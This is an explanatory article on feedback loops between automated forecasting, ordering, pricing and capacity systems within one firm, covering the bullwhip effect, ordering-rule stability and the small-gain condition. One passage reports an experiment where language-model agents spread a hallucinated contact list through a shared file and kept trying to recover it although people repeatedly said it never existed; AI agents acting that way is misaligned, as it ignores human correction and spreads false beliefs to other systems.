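# Feedback loops between AI systems that make linked operational decisions in one organisation

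## What linked decision systems are and how they form loops

Linked decision systems are two or more automated systems in one organisation whose decisions change each other's inputs. A company may use one program to forecast demand, another to order stock, another to set prices and another to plan warehouse space. Even if each program does its own job correctly, the company can end up with far too much stock, too little, or one followed by the other, because the effects of a decision can pass through other programs and return to the one that made it.

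Business teachers tell a story, older than the current software, about linked decisions forming a loop. In the story, Volvo had built more green cars than it could sell, so the sales and marketing staff cut prices and, with a lot of effort, sold them. Nobody told the production staff about the discounts. They saw reports that green cars were selling, took this for demand, and built more. Watson (2017), in *Four Lessons from Hau Lee's Green Car Story*, retells it as he heard it in the late 1990s or early 2000s from Hau Lee, a Stanford professor who studies supply chains. It is a teaching story rather than a documented case. Watson gives no production figures and is unsure whether Volvo made a little money on the discounted cars or lost some.

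Everyone in the story acts reasonably. The surplus was real, the discounts worked and the sales reports were accurate, but production did not know why the cars had sold. Watson warns that a company automates the same mistake if the only input to its production program is the number of cars sold by colour. He would also feed in the discount, the profit on each sale and how long the car had stood unsold.

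### A retailer with four systems

Imagine a retailer that has automated four kinds of decision, each with its own system.

| System | What it reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Past sales | Expected sales of each product in the coming weeks |
| Stock ordering | The forecast, stock on hand, available warehouse space | How much to buy from suppliers |
| Pricing | The forecast, stock on hand | Shelf prices, including markdowns |
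| Warehouse capacity | The forecast, open orders | Staff shifts and the space for each product group |

Suppose the ordering system buys too many garden chairs. The pricing system responds to the high stock by marking the chairs down, and customers buy more of them. A week later, those extra sales are part of the sales history and raise the forecast for chairs, so the ordering system buys more and the retailer has a surplus again. The capacity system responds to the larger orders by giving chairs more floor space, which raises the limit on how many the ordering system can buy.

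The systems in this chain are linked in different ways. The simplest link is a direct hand-off, where one system's output is another's input, as when the ordering system reads the forecast. An engineer can find this kind of link in the code. Hand-offs can also go in both directions. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), a survey of maintenance problems in software built from AI agents, gives the example of agents that repeatedly validate each other's outputs with nothing outside the pair to correct them.

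Systems can also be linked through a shared record. The retailer's ordering and pricing systems both use the same stock table, so a wrong entry can affect both even if they have no direct connection. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes how a model's predictions end up in files or logs where other teams' systems use them without anyone telling the model's owners. The paper calls these systems "undeclared consumers". *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists the problem and traces it to internal teams that reuse AI components without registering their use.

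Agents built on language models can pass beliefs as well as numbers to each other through a shared record. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The remaining agents treated the file as evidence that the list had once existed, and the whole group began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

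The hardest link to find runs through the world outside the software, so a diagram of data flows between the programs would not show it. The retailer's pricing system sends nothing to the forecasting system, but it changes customers' behaviour, which the forecast is based on. Sculley and colleagues use the term "hidden feedback loops" for cases where two systems influence each other in this way. In their example, one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes where users click, which changes the data the other learns from.

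### Gain, delay and circular dependency

A feedback loop is a chain of influence through which a system's decision affects its own later decisions. The loop can strengthen or weaken a change, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes in its definition. Systems often need feedback to work. For example, an ordering system that buys less when the shelves are full forms a loop with the stock it controls, and without that loop the warehouse could overflow.

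Loop gain is the factor by which one full trip round the loop multiplies a small change. For example, suppose the discounts clear 100 surplus green cars. If production then builds 100 extra, and these don't sell at full price either, the surplus returns to 100 and the gain is 1. If the planners attribute half the sales to the discount and build only 50 extra, the gain is 0.5, and the later surpluses shrink to 25 and then to about 12. If they mistake the sales for the start of a trend and build 120 extra, the gain is 1.2, and the surplus grows to 144 and then to about 173. With a constant gain *g*, a change of size *x* becomes *gⁿx* after *n* trips.

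The gain can also be negative, so that the loop answers a change with one in the opposite direction. A surplus of 100 chairs might lead the ordering system to cut its purchases so much that the retailer is later 50 short. With this gain of −0.5, the swings shrink from 100 over to 50 short to 25 over. At −1.2, each swing would be larger than the last. In practice the gain does not stay constant, because warehouses fill up and orders cannot fall below zero, so the simple formula describes the early stages of a disturbance better than the later ones.

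Delay is the time between a decision and its visible effect. Suppose that chair stock is 100 below target, deliveries take three weeks, and the ordering system counts only the chairs on the shelf, ignoring those already on the way. It orders 100 chairs this week and, because the shelf is still 100 short, another 100 in each of the next two weeks. Each order matches the shortfall on the shelf that day, but the first delivery closes the gap and the other two put the retailer 200 over target. Correcting that surplus is subject to the same three-week delay. Such delays contribute to the bullwhip effect, in which order variability grows from one stage of a supply chain to the next stage upstream. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analysed this effect for a series of separate companies.

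A circular dependency is a stricter kind of loop, in which each system needs the output of the next, directly or through others, to produce its own. Suppose the retailer's ordering system can place an order only after the capacity system has confirmed space, and the capacity system confirms space only for orders that already exist. This causes no trouble for chairs, which already have both, but a new product has neither and so never gets either. Whether such a loop can get stuck depends on what a system does when an input is missing. A system that carries on with last week's figure keeps the loop running, perhaps badly, while one that waits for a fresh figure may hold up all the systems that depend on it.

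### Settling, oscillation, runaway and deadlock

After a disturbance, linked systems may settle, meaning that orders, prices and stock return to their earlier steady values or reach new ones. Designers usually want this, but a steady value can still be a bad one. For example, a retailer's stock can settle at a level where chairs fill half the warehouse.

Oscillation is repeated overshooting above and below the target. The swings may die out, persist at the same size or grow. The retailer would notice weeks of surplus stock and markdowns followed by weeks of empty shelves, and the warehouse would alternate between having too many staff and too few.

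In a runaway, a change in one direction causes further change in the same direction, without reversing. The green cars are an upward runaway, but a runaway can also go downwards. If the forecast for a product is too low, the ordering system buys too little and the shelf is empty by Wednesday. The sales history records only the sales that took place, so the low forecast appears correct and the next order may be smaller still. The process stops when the retailer no longer stocks the product and the forecast of zero sales is accurate because there is nothing to sell.

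A circular dependency can produce deadlock, in which each system waits for another and none can proceed. On a chart, deadlock can look like settling because the numbers have stopped moving. Making the systems react more cautiously to new data may calm an oscillation, but it will not fix a deadlock, because deadlocked systems are not reacting at all.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* applies terms from the mathematical study of change over time to groups of AI agents. A fixed point is a state in which a system stays once it gets there, and a limit cycle is an oscillation that repeats indefinitely. Chaos is irregular movement that never quite repeats, even though the system's rules involve no randomness, so a manager could easily mistake chaotic orders for erratic customer demand.

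### One organisation, several owners

Feedback loops also form between companies, most famously between the trading programs of rival firms. Inside one company, however, a single organisation governs every system and can act on any of them without asking anyone else. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute. A trading firm cannot freeze a competitor's algorithm, but the retailer can freeze its own prices for a fortnight to see whether orders calm down.

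The term refers to systems under one organisation's authority, so it still applies when an outside vendor runs one of the models for the retailer. It no longer applies when a supplier uses its own agent to respond to the retailer's orders, because the system then includes a part that the retailer does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may overlook this.

For a single organisation, Reid and colleagues concentrate on misunderstandings between agents and on errors, false beliefs, private data or malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. They discuss oscillation and amplifying feedback in relation to large numbers of agents in environments that several parties share. Their catalogue is deliberately selective, but the gap matters because the retailer's chairs pile up without any misunderstanding, false entry or outside involvement.

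Authority over every system is also less useful when nobody exercises it over all of them together, and different departments often own different systems. Sculley and colleagues describe how improving a signal owned by one team can harm a model owned by another. Suppose the retailer's forecast has always run 10% too high, and the ordering team has tuned its system to allow for that. The forecasting team then corrects the error. For true sales of 100, the forecast falls from 110 to 100, but the ordering system still makes its old allowance and buys about 91, causing a shortage.

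Departments also answer for different results. Bruggen, Krishnan and Sedatole (2011) studied a firm that judged its production managers largely on short-term unit costs and profits. The managers considered the short-term benefits of producing more but not the cost of disposing of the excess stock, which the accounting system recorded at a different point in the value chain. The study covered managers in only one firm and involved no automated systems. Still, a company that builds a system for each department is likely to build that department's performance measure into it.

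At the retailer, the forecasting team might be judged on forecast accuracy, the ordering team on avoiding empty shelves and the pricing team on clearing old stock. All of these scores can look excellent while the loop continues. The forecast predicted high chair sales, and sales were high because the pricing system had cut the price. An overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the automated systems do, could check each score and find nothing to correct.

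### Which systems, and how many firms use them

A loop can run through any mixture of several kinds of system. Statistical forecasters project past sales forward. Optimisers search for the order or schedule with the lowest cost within stated limits. Learned policies are decision rules that a program has worked out by trial and error, often in a simulation. Language-model agents, the only recent kind, are programs in which a large language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and goes on to the next. Reid and colleagues study only language-model agents and do not claim that their work covers the other kinds, but the idea of singular governance depends on who controls a system, not on how it works inside.

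Language-model agents are spreading quickly in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27% a year earlier. The survey counts only agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, so it leaves out ordinary forecasting and optimisation systems. It also doesn't measure how many of these agents affect one another.

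Reid and colleagues describe the situation in mid-2026, based on conversations with a selection of companies. They had not yet seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, but agents working for different people were already linked, less visibly, through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

This is one reason there is little direct field evidence on AI systems interacting inside a single firm. Mathematical models can show exactly when a loop will oscillate or grow out of control, but only for the decision rules the modeller assumed. Studies of people show how managers and operators cope with delays and automation, but usually in a laboratory or with older equipment. Experiments with language-model agents use the newest technology, but only in simulated businesses. Incident reports and company data come from real operations, but they are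 the scarcest kind of evidence on these interactions.

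## Mathematical models of one forecasting and ordering loop

Researchers have modelled the loop between stock and orders more thoroughly than any other. A demand forecast sets a target stock level, and an ordering rule compares the current stock with that target and places an order. The goods arrive some weeks later, and the new stock level affects the next order. Researchers developed many of these models to explain the bullwhip effect, and most of the mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand.

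Jay Forrester described the effect in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), using case studies, and traced it to the structure and policies of companies. John Sterman (1989) attributed it to errors by the people who place the orders. Lee and colleagues (1997) used models to show that it would still appear if nobody made any errors. If errors cause the swings, a company can respond by training its buyers or replacing them with software, but if the swings come from sensible responses to delays, prices and shortages, accurate software will produce them too.

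### Four causes

Lee and colleagues begin with a retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Four conditions hold: the retailer does not use past sales to forecast, its supplier never runs out and always takes the same time to deliver, there is no fixed charge for placing an order, and the purchase price never changes. The retailer's cheapest policy is to restock to the same target every week, so each order equals the previous week's sales. Dropping any one of the four conditions can make orders more variable than sales.

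Demand signal processing begins when the retailer forecasts from past sales. The retailer then treats a busy week as a sign of more busy weeks and orders extra.

Customers batch their orders because each order costs money to place, so they save up their needs and order weekly or monthly. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, a companion article for managers, report Procter & Gamble's estimate that each customer invoice cost between $35 and $75 to process. The effect of batching on the variance of orders depends on which days customers choose. Suppose ten shops each sell 20 chairs a day on average, with a variance of 25, and each shop orders once every five working days. Total customer demand has a daily variance of 250. If two shops order each day, the variance of daily orders at the warehouse is also 250. If the shops choose their days at random, the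 formulas in the 1997 models give 16,250, and if all ten order on Mondays, 160,250. A single chain can assign ordering days to its own shops, but independent retailers have little reason to coordinate theirs.

When prices fluctuate, it makes sense to buy early. In one modelled example, a retailer raises its stock to 100 units when the price is low, buys nothing until stock falls below 30, and then keeps it at 30 until the next offer. Customers buy throughout, but the supplier receives one large order followed by a period with no orders. Discounts can also encourage batching. *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains* (Disney and Lambrecht, 2008) cites the Italian pasta maker Barilla, which long gave special discounts to customers who ordered full truckloads.

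Shortage gaming occurs when a supplier rations scarce goods in proportion to orders and buyers respond by ordering more than they need. If everyone receives half of what they order, a retailer that needs 100 units has good reason to order more than 100. Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer in this way, and orders surged. Its managers could not tell real demand from phantom orders, and many resellers cancelled orders once the rationing ended. The excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars. Allocating goods by past sales removes much of the reason to exaggerate. Lee and colleagues note that General Motors did this with its dealers.

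These examples mostly concern separate companies, but the effect can also occur within one company. When Hewlett-Packard's executives examined sales of one printer, they found that a major reseller's orders fluctuated more than its sales. The printer division's orders to the company's own integrated circuit division fluctuated even more.

### The order-up-to rule step by step

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, put a number on demand signal processing. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter, set out the derivation. Their retailer follows an order-up-to rule, which raises stock on hand plus pipeline stock, less backlog, to a target level each period. Pipeline stock means goods ordered but not yet received, and backlog means customer orders still waiting for goods. Each week the retailer does three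 things:

1. It averages its sales over the last *p* weeks. This moving average is its forecast for one week.
2. It multiplies the forecast by the lead time *L* to get the target, and may add some safety stock.
3. It orders the difference between the target and what it has on hand and on the way, less any backlog.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 chairs a week, with *L* = 3, *p* = 6 and no safety stock, so its target is 300 chairs. One week it sells 120. This raises the six-week average from 100 to 103.3 and the target, which is three weeks of forecast sales, to 310. The shop orders 130 chairs, 120 to replace those it sold and 10 to reach the new target. Sales rose by 20 but the order rose by 30, because the extra sales increased both the number of chairs to replace and the target.

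If sales then return to 100, the shop orders 100 a week for five weeks. In the sixth week, the busy week drops out of the average, so the target falls back to 300 and the shop orders only 90. The supplier receives an order well above normal and, six weeks later, one below normal, even though customers never bought fewer than 100 chairs a week.

The same reasoning works for any pattern of sales. Each order *q* equals last week's sales plus the change in the target. The average changes only because the newest week enters and the oldest leaves, so if *D* stands for weekly demand,

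*qₜ = (1 + L/p) Dₜ₋₁ − (L/p) Dₜ₋ₚ₋₁*

If demand in each week is independent of demand in the others, the variance of the order is the demand variance multiplied by the sum of the two squared coefficients, (1 + *L/p*)² + (*L/p*)². Multiplied out, this gives the bound:

*order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²*

The two sides are equal when the retailer holds no safety stock that it recalculates from recent forecast errors. Recalculating safety stock this way can only add variance, but in simulations by Chen and colleagues the bound remained a good estimate even with recalculation included.

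With *L* = 3 and *p* = 6, the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The standard deviation, measured in chairs, is then about 1.6 times as large for orders as for sales. Averaging over twelve weeks instead of six lowers the variance ratio to 1.625, but the forecast then takes twelve weeks to fully reflect a lasting change in demand.

The bound depends only on the ratio *L/p*, so a shop whose lead time doubles must average over twice as many weeks to keep its orders equally steady. Applying the formula also requires checking what *L* includes. In *deepbullwhip*, a paper that presents a simulation program for supply chains, Arief (2026) states the same bound with *L* defined as the delivery time plus one review period, so a shop that orders weekly and waits two weeks for delivery has an *L* of 3.

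The choice of forecasting method also matters, even between equally accurate methods. Chen and colleagues compared a moving average with exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. They assumed independent demand and set both methods so that their forecast errors had the same variance. With *L* = 3, their formula gives a ratio of about 3.57 for exponential smoothing, compared with 2.5 for the equivalent six-week moving average.

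Adding a trend estimate to exponential smoothing makes orders even more variable, even if demand has no trend, because the retailer must estimate another quantity from noisy data. The size of the true trend does not affect this variability. However, Arief cites work by Wright and Yuan in which two trend-following methods produced substantially less amplification than standard moving averages.

### Amplification without a mistake

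A shop has reason to update its target because it does not know for certain that its average demand will stay constant, and with a fixed target it would miss a real change. But if demand is independent from week to week around a constant mean, a busy week does not help predict the next, and ordering the extra 10 chairs was a mistake. The shop would then have done better to leave its target alone, which would also have removed the amplification.

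Lee and colleagues answer this objection more directly. They assume that a week of high demand tends to follow another, and that the retailer knows this pattern exactly and orders to minimise its expected costs. Its orders still vary more than its sales, and the difference grows with the lead time. For example, if half of any departure from average demand carries over to the next week, their formula puts the variance of orders at 1.75 times that of sales with no delivery delay, and about 2.64 times with a two-week delay. This retailer is right to order extra after a busy week, so the amplified variability that reaches the supplier is a side effect of good decisions and requires neither a mistake nor bad intent.

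### Three stages, with and without shared data

Suppose the shop orders from a regional warehouse, which orders from a factory, which orders its materials from a supplier. The shop, warehouse and factory all use the same rule with *L* = 3 and *p* = 6. If each stage forecasts from the orders it receives, Chen and colleagues' lower bound for the whole chain is the product of the bounds for the single stages, 2.5³ or about 15.6. If every stage instead forecasts from customer demand, the lead times add up to 9 weeks, and the formula gives 1 + 18/6 + 162/36 = 8.5. The figure of 8.5 is exact if the stages do not recalculate their safety stock.

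The comparison understates the benefit of sharing, because 15.6 is a lower bound. Applying the ordering rule three times in a row, again without safety stock, gives the exact figure, about 24.1. The table shows order variance as a multiple of customer demand variance.

| Orders placed by | Each stage forecasts from incoming orders: lower bound | The same: exact value | All stages forecast from customer demand |
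|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Warehouse | 6.25 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Factory | 15.6 | 24.1 | 8.5 |

The exact values are higher because the orders the warehouse receives are not independent. When the shop's order of 130 drops out of the warehouse's six-week average, the shop is placing its low order of 90, so the warehouse has two reasons to order less at the same time.

Sharing sales data reduces the growth in orders from stage to stage but does not eliminate it, because each stage still orders extra to cover its own lead time. After the week with 120 sales, the shop orders 130. A warehouse that sees only this order treats it as a rise of 30 and orders 145, and the factory then orders 167.5. With shared data, the warehouse knows that customers bought only 20 extra chairs. It passes on the order for 130 and adds 10 for its own higher target, making 140, and the factory orders 150.

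Stages that share data can still produce different forecasts if they use different methods. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest letting one member of the chain do the forecasting and ordering for the others. Separate companies need a contract for this, but a company that owns all three stages can decide to do it on its own. Some variability would probably remain. *Hidden causes behind fluctuating demand in supply chains*, the Stockholm School of Economics' summary of a study by Brauch, Mohaghegh and Größler, lists variable lead times among the structural causes that companies cannot completely eliminate even under perfect conditions.

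### What the calculations assume

These models assume that the retailer can return excess stock at no cost, because the ordering formula sometimes gives a negative order. Chen and colleagues report that the assumption made little difference in their simulations. Lee and colleagues think it may not be critical when average demand is large compared with its fluctuations and the lead time is short.

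The fixed lead time is a more serious simplification, since real deliveries come early or late and the retailer has to forecast lead times as well as demand. Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, calculated the variance ratio for a retailer that forecasts both with moving averages, and found two additional terms that increase the amplification. Michna, Disney and Nielsen (2017), in *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, extended the analysis to demand that is correlated from week to week.

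The formulas also assume much simpler demand than most businesses face. Arief lists several assumptions that real supply chains violate, including demand with a stable pattern and suppliers with unlimited capacity. In his simulations of the order-up-to rule, amplification differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real semiconductor billings. The figure of 2.5 therefore illustrates how lead time and forecasting interact in a simple case, and a company is unlikely to find the same figure in its own records.

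The models also usually treat the stages as separate firms, but the algebra does not depend on who owns them, so it applies equally to departments that follow the same decision rules. The models assume that customer demand does not respond to the retailer's stock or prices, so they cannot represent a markdown triggered by high stock. They also keep each stage's decision rule fixed, so the same inputs always produce the same order. Language-model agents may produce different orders from the same inputs, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent bullwhip" for the growth of such differences between repeated runs.

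### How delay turns correction into oscillation

In the calculations so far, orders swing because demand does, but a badly designed ordering rule can also make them swing while demand stays constant. Suppose a retailer orders enough each week to replace its sales, plus a share *a* of the current shortfall. When it has a surplus, it orders correspondingly less than it sells. It counts only the stock on its shelves and ignores orders already on the way, as people often do.

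Let *x(t)* be the stock error in week *t*, positive for a surplus and negative for a shortage. Normal orders and sales cancel out, so the error changes only when an earlier correction arrives:

*x(t+1) = x(t) − a·x(t−k)*

When a correction arrives, the information behind it is *k* weeks old. An order affects stock one week later when *k* = 0 and three weeks later when *k* = 2.

In the earlier example, the ordering system that turned a shortage of 100 garden chairs into a surplus of 200 had *k* = 2 and *a* = 1. If it continues this way, it will next produce a shortage of 400 and then a surplus of 700. These figures assume that weekly sales are large enough for the system to make its cuts without orders reaching zero. Once orders reached zero, the surplus could shrink only as fast as customers bought the chairs.

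With a smaller correction of *a* = 0.5, the same shortage of 100 leads to a surplus of 75, then a shortage of 56, then a surplus of 41, so the swings die out. An even smaller share avoids overshooting altogether. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) gives the exact limit for *k* ≥ 1, which is that *a* must be no greater than *kᵏ/(k+1)ᵏ⁺¹*. For *k* = 2 this is 4/27, or about 0.148. At this limit the shortage shrinks steadily, but the retailer is still 13 chairs short after ten weeks.

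The swings stop dying out when *a* reaches 2 sin(π/(4*k*+2)). At that value they repeat forever at the same size, and each full swing takes 4*k* + 2 weeks.

| Delay *k* | No overshooting if *a* is at most | Swings die out if *a* is below | Length of a full swing at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 weeks |

The swings grow above the limit in the third column. A rule that has worked for years can therefore become unstable without any change to its code. For example, a system that corrects half of every shortage settles at *k* = 2, but its swings grow if deliveries take one week longer.

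Counting pipeline stock removes this problem. Let *y(t)* be the gap between the target and all the stock that the retailer has on hand or on order, less backlog. An order closes part of this gap as soon as the retailer places it, however long the delivery takes, so

*y(t+1) = (1 − a)·y(t)*

The delay no longer appears in the equation. The gap shrinks to zero for any share *a* above 0 and below 2. At *a* = 1.5, a gap of 100 becomes an excess of 50, then a gap of 25, so the system overshoots but settles. At *a* = 1, the system orders the missing 100 chairs once and waits. This is the order-up-to rule, which therefore creates no oscillation of its own when the target stays fixed.

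The ordering system needs an up-to-date record of its open orders to do this. If the record omits orders placed in the last week, the system behaves as it would with *k* = 1 and does not settle if the share is 1 or more. If the record omits the last two weeks of orders, the limit falls to 0.618. A company that keeps deliveries, open orders and stock in separate databases could bring back the delay without noticing.

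In the model that Chen and colleagues studied, the retailer's orders vary more than its sales because it keeps changing its target stock level. The retailer already counts pipeline stock (goods ordered but not yet received), so counting it does not remove this amplification.

### Smoother orders at a cost in stock

Some ordering rules reduce the variability. The proportional order-up-to rule counts pipeline stock but closes only a share *a* of the gap to the target each week. Suppose the target is fixed, weekly demand is independent and *L* = 3. With *a* = 1, order variance equals demand variance and stock variance is 3 times demand variance. Cutting *a* to 0.5 lowers order variance to a third of demand variance and raises stock variance only to about 3.3 times demand variance. At *a* = 0.2, order variance falls to a ninth of demand variance, but stock variance reaches about 4.8 times demand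 variance.

The stock becomes more variable because it now absorbs changes in demand that the orders would otherwise pass on to the supplier. The retailer must hold more safety stock or accept more empty shelves. Arief credits Disney and Towill with showing that the rule that gives the steadiest orders need not give the steadiest stock. He also cites work by Dejonckheere and others on how smoothing reduces the largest amplification but makes stock recover more slowly. *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect* (Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues, 2003) analyses the ordering rule as a control system, like a thermostat.

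The right amount of smoothing depends on costs at both the factory and the shops it supplies. A factory that pays for overtime and idle machines benefits from steady orders, while a shop with unpredictable customers may lose more from slow replenishment. Chen and Samroengraja's *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* models a factory with limited capacity that supplies several shops, with lower transport costs per unit for larger shipments. It compares two widely used types of replenishment strategy and finds that the one with less volatile orders to the factory does not necessarily have the lower total cost.

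## Mathematical models of several systems acting on the same stock

The models of a single ordering loop assume that customers buy the same amount whatever the retailer does. If the retailer also automates its prices, two systems change its stock of garden chairs, the ordering system by controlling how many arrive and the pricing system by influencing how many customers buy.

### Two stable systems that are unstable together

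In this invented example, an ordering system and a pricing system aim for the same stock target, and their corrections take effect one week late. If stock is 100 chairs too high, the ordering system buys 60 fewer chairs than normal and the pricing system cuts the price by enough to sell 60 more. In a shortage they do the reverse. The example assumes that normal demand is large enough to keep both sales and orders above zero.

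Let *x(t)* be the stock error in week *t*. Either system acting alone gives

*x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.6·x(t−1)*

When both act, their corrections add up:

*x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2·x(t−1)*

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock error with one system | 100 | 100 | 40 | −20 | −44 | −32 | −6 |
| Stock error with both | 100 | 100 | −20 | −140 | −116 | 52 | 191 |

With one system running, the swings die out, but with both they grow by about 10% a week on average. At this delay, a single ordering loop is stable as long as it corrects less than the whole error each week. The same limit applies to the two systems' combined correction, which is 1.2 times the error. Both systems will pass if each team tests its own with the other switched off.

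Counting pipeline stock stops the oscillation in a single ordering loop, but it helps less when a pricing system acts on the same stock. If the ordering system counts its own orders and the pricing system still uses only the stock on the shelf, the retailer is 104 chairs short in week 3, 94 over in week 6 and 78 short in week 9. The swings shrink slowly because the record of open orders does not include the extra sales from the latest price cut. If both systems counted expected sales as well as open orders, the remaining gap would go from 100 to −20 to 4.

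Computer engineers have run into the same problem. *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior* (Abdelzaher, 2008), a set of teaching slides, describes a web server with two automatic policies. One saves energy by slowing the processor when there is little work, and the other admits fewer requests when responses are slow. When there is little work, the first policy slows the processor, so responses take longer. The second policy then admits fewer requests, which leaves the server with even less work.

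Abdelzaher finds feedback loops by drawing each influence as an arrow, marked plus if cause and effect move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop gives a plus if the loop reinforces a change and a minus if it counteracts one. Each of the two server policies forms a negative loop on its own, but the loop that runs through both is positive.

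The signs would not reveal the problem with the garden chairs, because ordering and pricing both counteract the stock error but together overcorrect it. Abdelzaher gives a similar case, in which one policy slows processors and another switches whole machines on and off. Their combined loop is still negative but potentially unstable.

Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Adaptive Components*, tested two energy-saving policies on a farm of 17 servers. One slowed the processors and the other switched machines on and off. Each policy saved energy alone, but energy use rose when they ran together, because slower processors lengthened response times and this caused the on/off policy to switch on more machines. A redesign that chose processor speed and the number of running machines together cut energy use by more than 50% when the workload was not high. The test used real machines,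 but the policies managed computing capacity rather than stock.

### Circular dependency as a fixed-point problem

Systems can also form a loop through their plans, before a single chair moves. Let the forecast *F* depend on the price *P* in dollars, the order *Q* on the forecast, and the price on the order:

*F = 300 − 10P*

*Q = F*

*P = 25 − 0.05Q*

Each extra dollar on the price reduces the retailer's sales by 10 chairs, and each extra chair ordered lowers the price by 5 cents. The forecast, order and price can't be calculated separately, because each depends on another. The equations all hold when the forecast and order are 100 chairs and the price is $20. These values are the fixed point, because running the systems again from them gives the same values.

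If the initial forecast is 110 chairs, the pricing system sets a price of $19.50, which gives a forecast of 105. The next round gives $19.75 and 102.5, so the forecast moves back towards 100. If the pricing rule is instead *P = 32 − 0.12Q*, the fixed point is still 100 chairs at $20, but a forecast of 110 rises to 112 and then 114.4.

The difference comes from the loop gain, the factor by which each round multiplies the forecast's gap from its fixed point. If the forecast is *e* chairs above that point, the first pricing rule sets the price 0.05*e* dollars lower, so the next forecast is 10 × 0.05*e*, or 0.5*e*, chairs above it. If a one-dollar increase in price changes the forecast by *b* chairs, and a one-chair increase in the forecast changes the price by *d* dollars, the gain is *g = bd*. The gain is negative if the pricing system raises prices for larger orders, perhaps to cover overtime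 in the warehouse.

| Pricing rule | Loop gain | Forecasts from a start of 110 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P = 25 − 0.05Q* | 0.5 | 110, 105, 102.5 | Settles at 100 |
| *P = 32 − 0.12Q* | 1.2 | 110, 112, 114.4 | Runs away |
| *P = 15 + 0.05Q* | −0.5 | 110, 95, 102.5 | Alternates and settles at 100 |
| *P = 8 + 0.12Q* | −1.2 | 110, 88, 114.4 | Alternates with growing swings |

The plans settle if the gain is between −1 and 1, move further and further in one direction if it is above 1, and alternate with growing swings if it is below −1. At a gain of exactly −1, they alternate forever between 110 and 90.

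At a gain of exactly 1, there may be any number of fixed points or none. With *P = 30 − 0.1Q*, each round returns the same forecast it started with, so a mistaken forecast of 110 stays at 110. With *P = 31 − 0.1Q*, each round lowers the forecast by 10, and no consistent plan exists.

All four rules in the table have the same fixed point, 100 chairs at $20. Solving the equations together gives this point but doesn't show whether the running systems would ever reach it. If the forecast runs away from the fixed point, its direction depends on the starting error. Under the rule with a gain of 1.2, a forecast of 90 falls to 88 and then 85.6.

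### The small-gain condition

Control theory has a test, the small-gain condition, that requires only rough information about each system. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a disturbance of any pattern. The condition is met when the product of the gains round a loop is less than 1, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round.

Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) give the theorem for two systems in *Input–Output Stability*, a chapter of a control engineering handbook. If each system has a finite gain and the product of the gains is below 1, the combination is stable. They also point out that the stability of both systems is neither sufficient nor necessary for the combination to be stable.

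In the planning loop with a gain of 0.5, the forecast multiplies a price change by 10 and the pricing rule multiplies an order change by 0.05, so the condition holds. Unlike the calculation above, the condition does not depend on the direction of each response or on delay. It therefore also covers the rule with a gain of −0.5, and the plans would still settle if each new price took three weeks to reach the forecasting system.

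The test is therefore cautious. Suppose an outside disturbance of up to 10 chairs a week in either direction affects the stock managed by the ordering system that corrects 0.6 of the stock error. The stock swings most, by about 33 chairs either way, when the disturbance follows a cycle of about seven and a half weeks. The ordering system's gain is therefore about 3.3. Multiplying this by the pricing system's 0.6 gives about 2, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. It would guarantee stability if the pricing system corrected less than about 0.3 of the error, although the pair remains stable up to 0.4.

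A company with more than two systems can have many loops to check. *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) gives a formula for the largest possible number of loops, which is 60 for four systems. The formula counts each loop once for every system at which it can start, so the 60 include only 20 different loops. Ten systems that all influence each other form more than a million different loops.

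Checking each loop separately is not enough when the influences on a system add up. If three systems each pass on 0.6 of any change to each of the other two, the gain is 0.36 round any pair and 0.216 round all three. Every loop seems safe because its gain is below 1. But each system receives changes from two others, so a change of 10 in all three becomes 12 after one round and 14.4 after the next.

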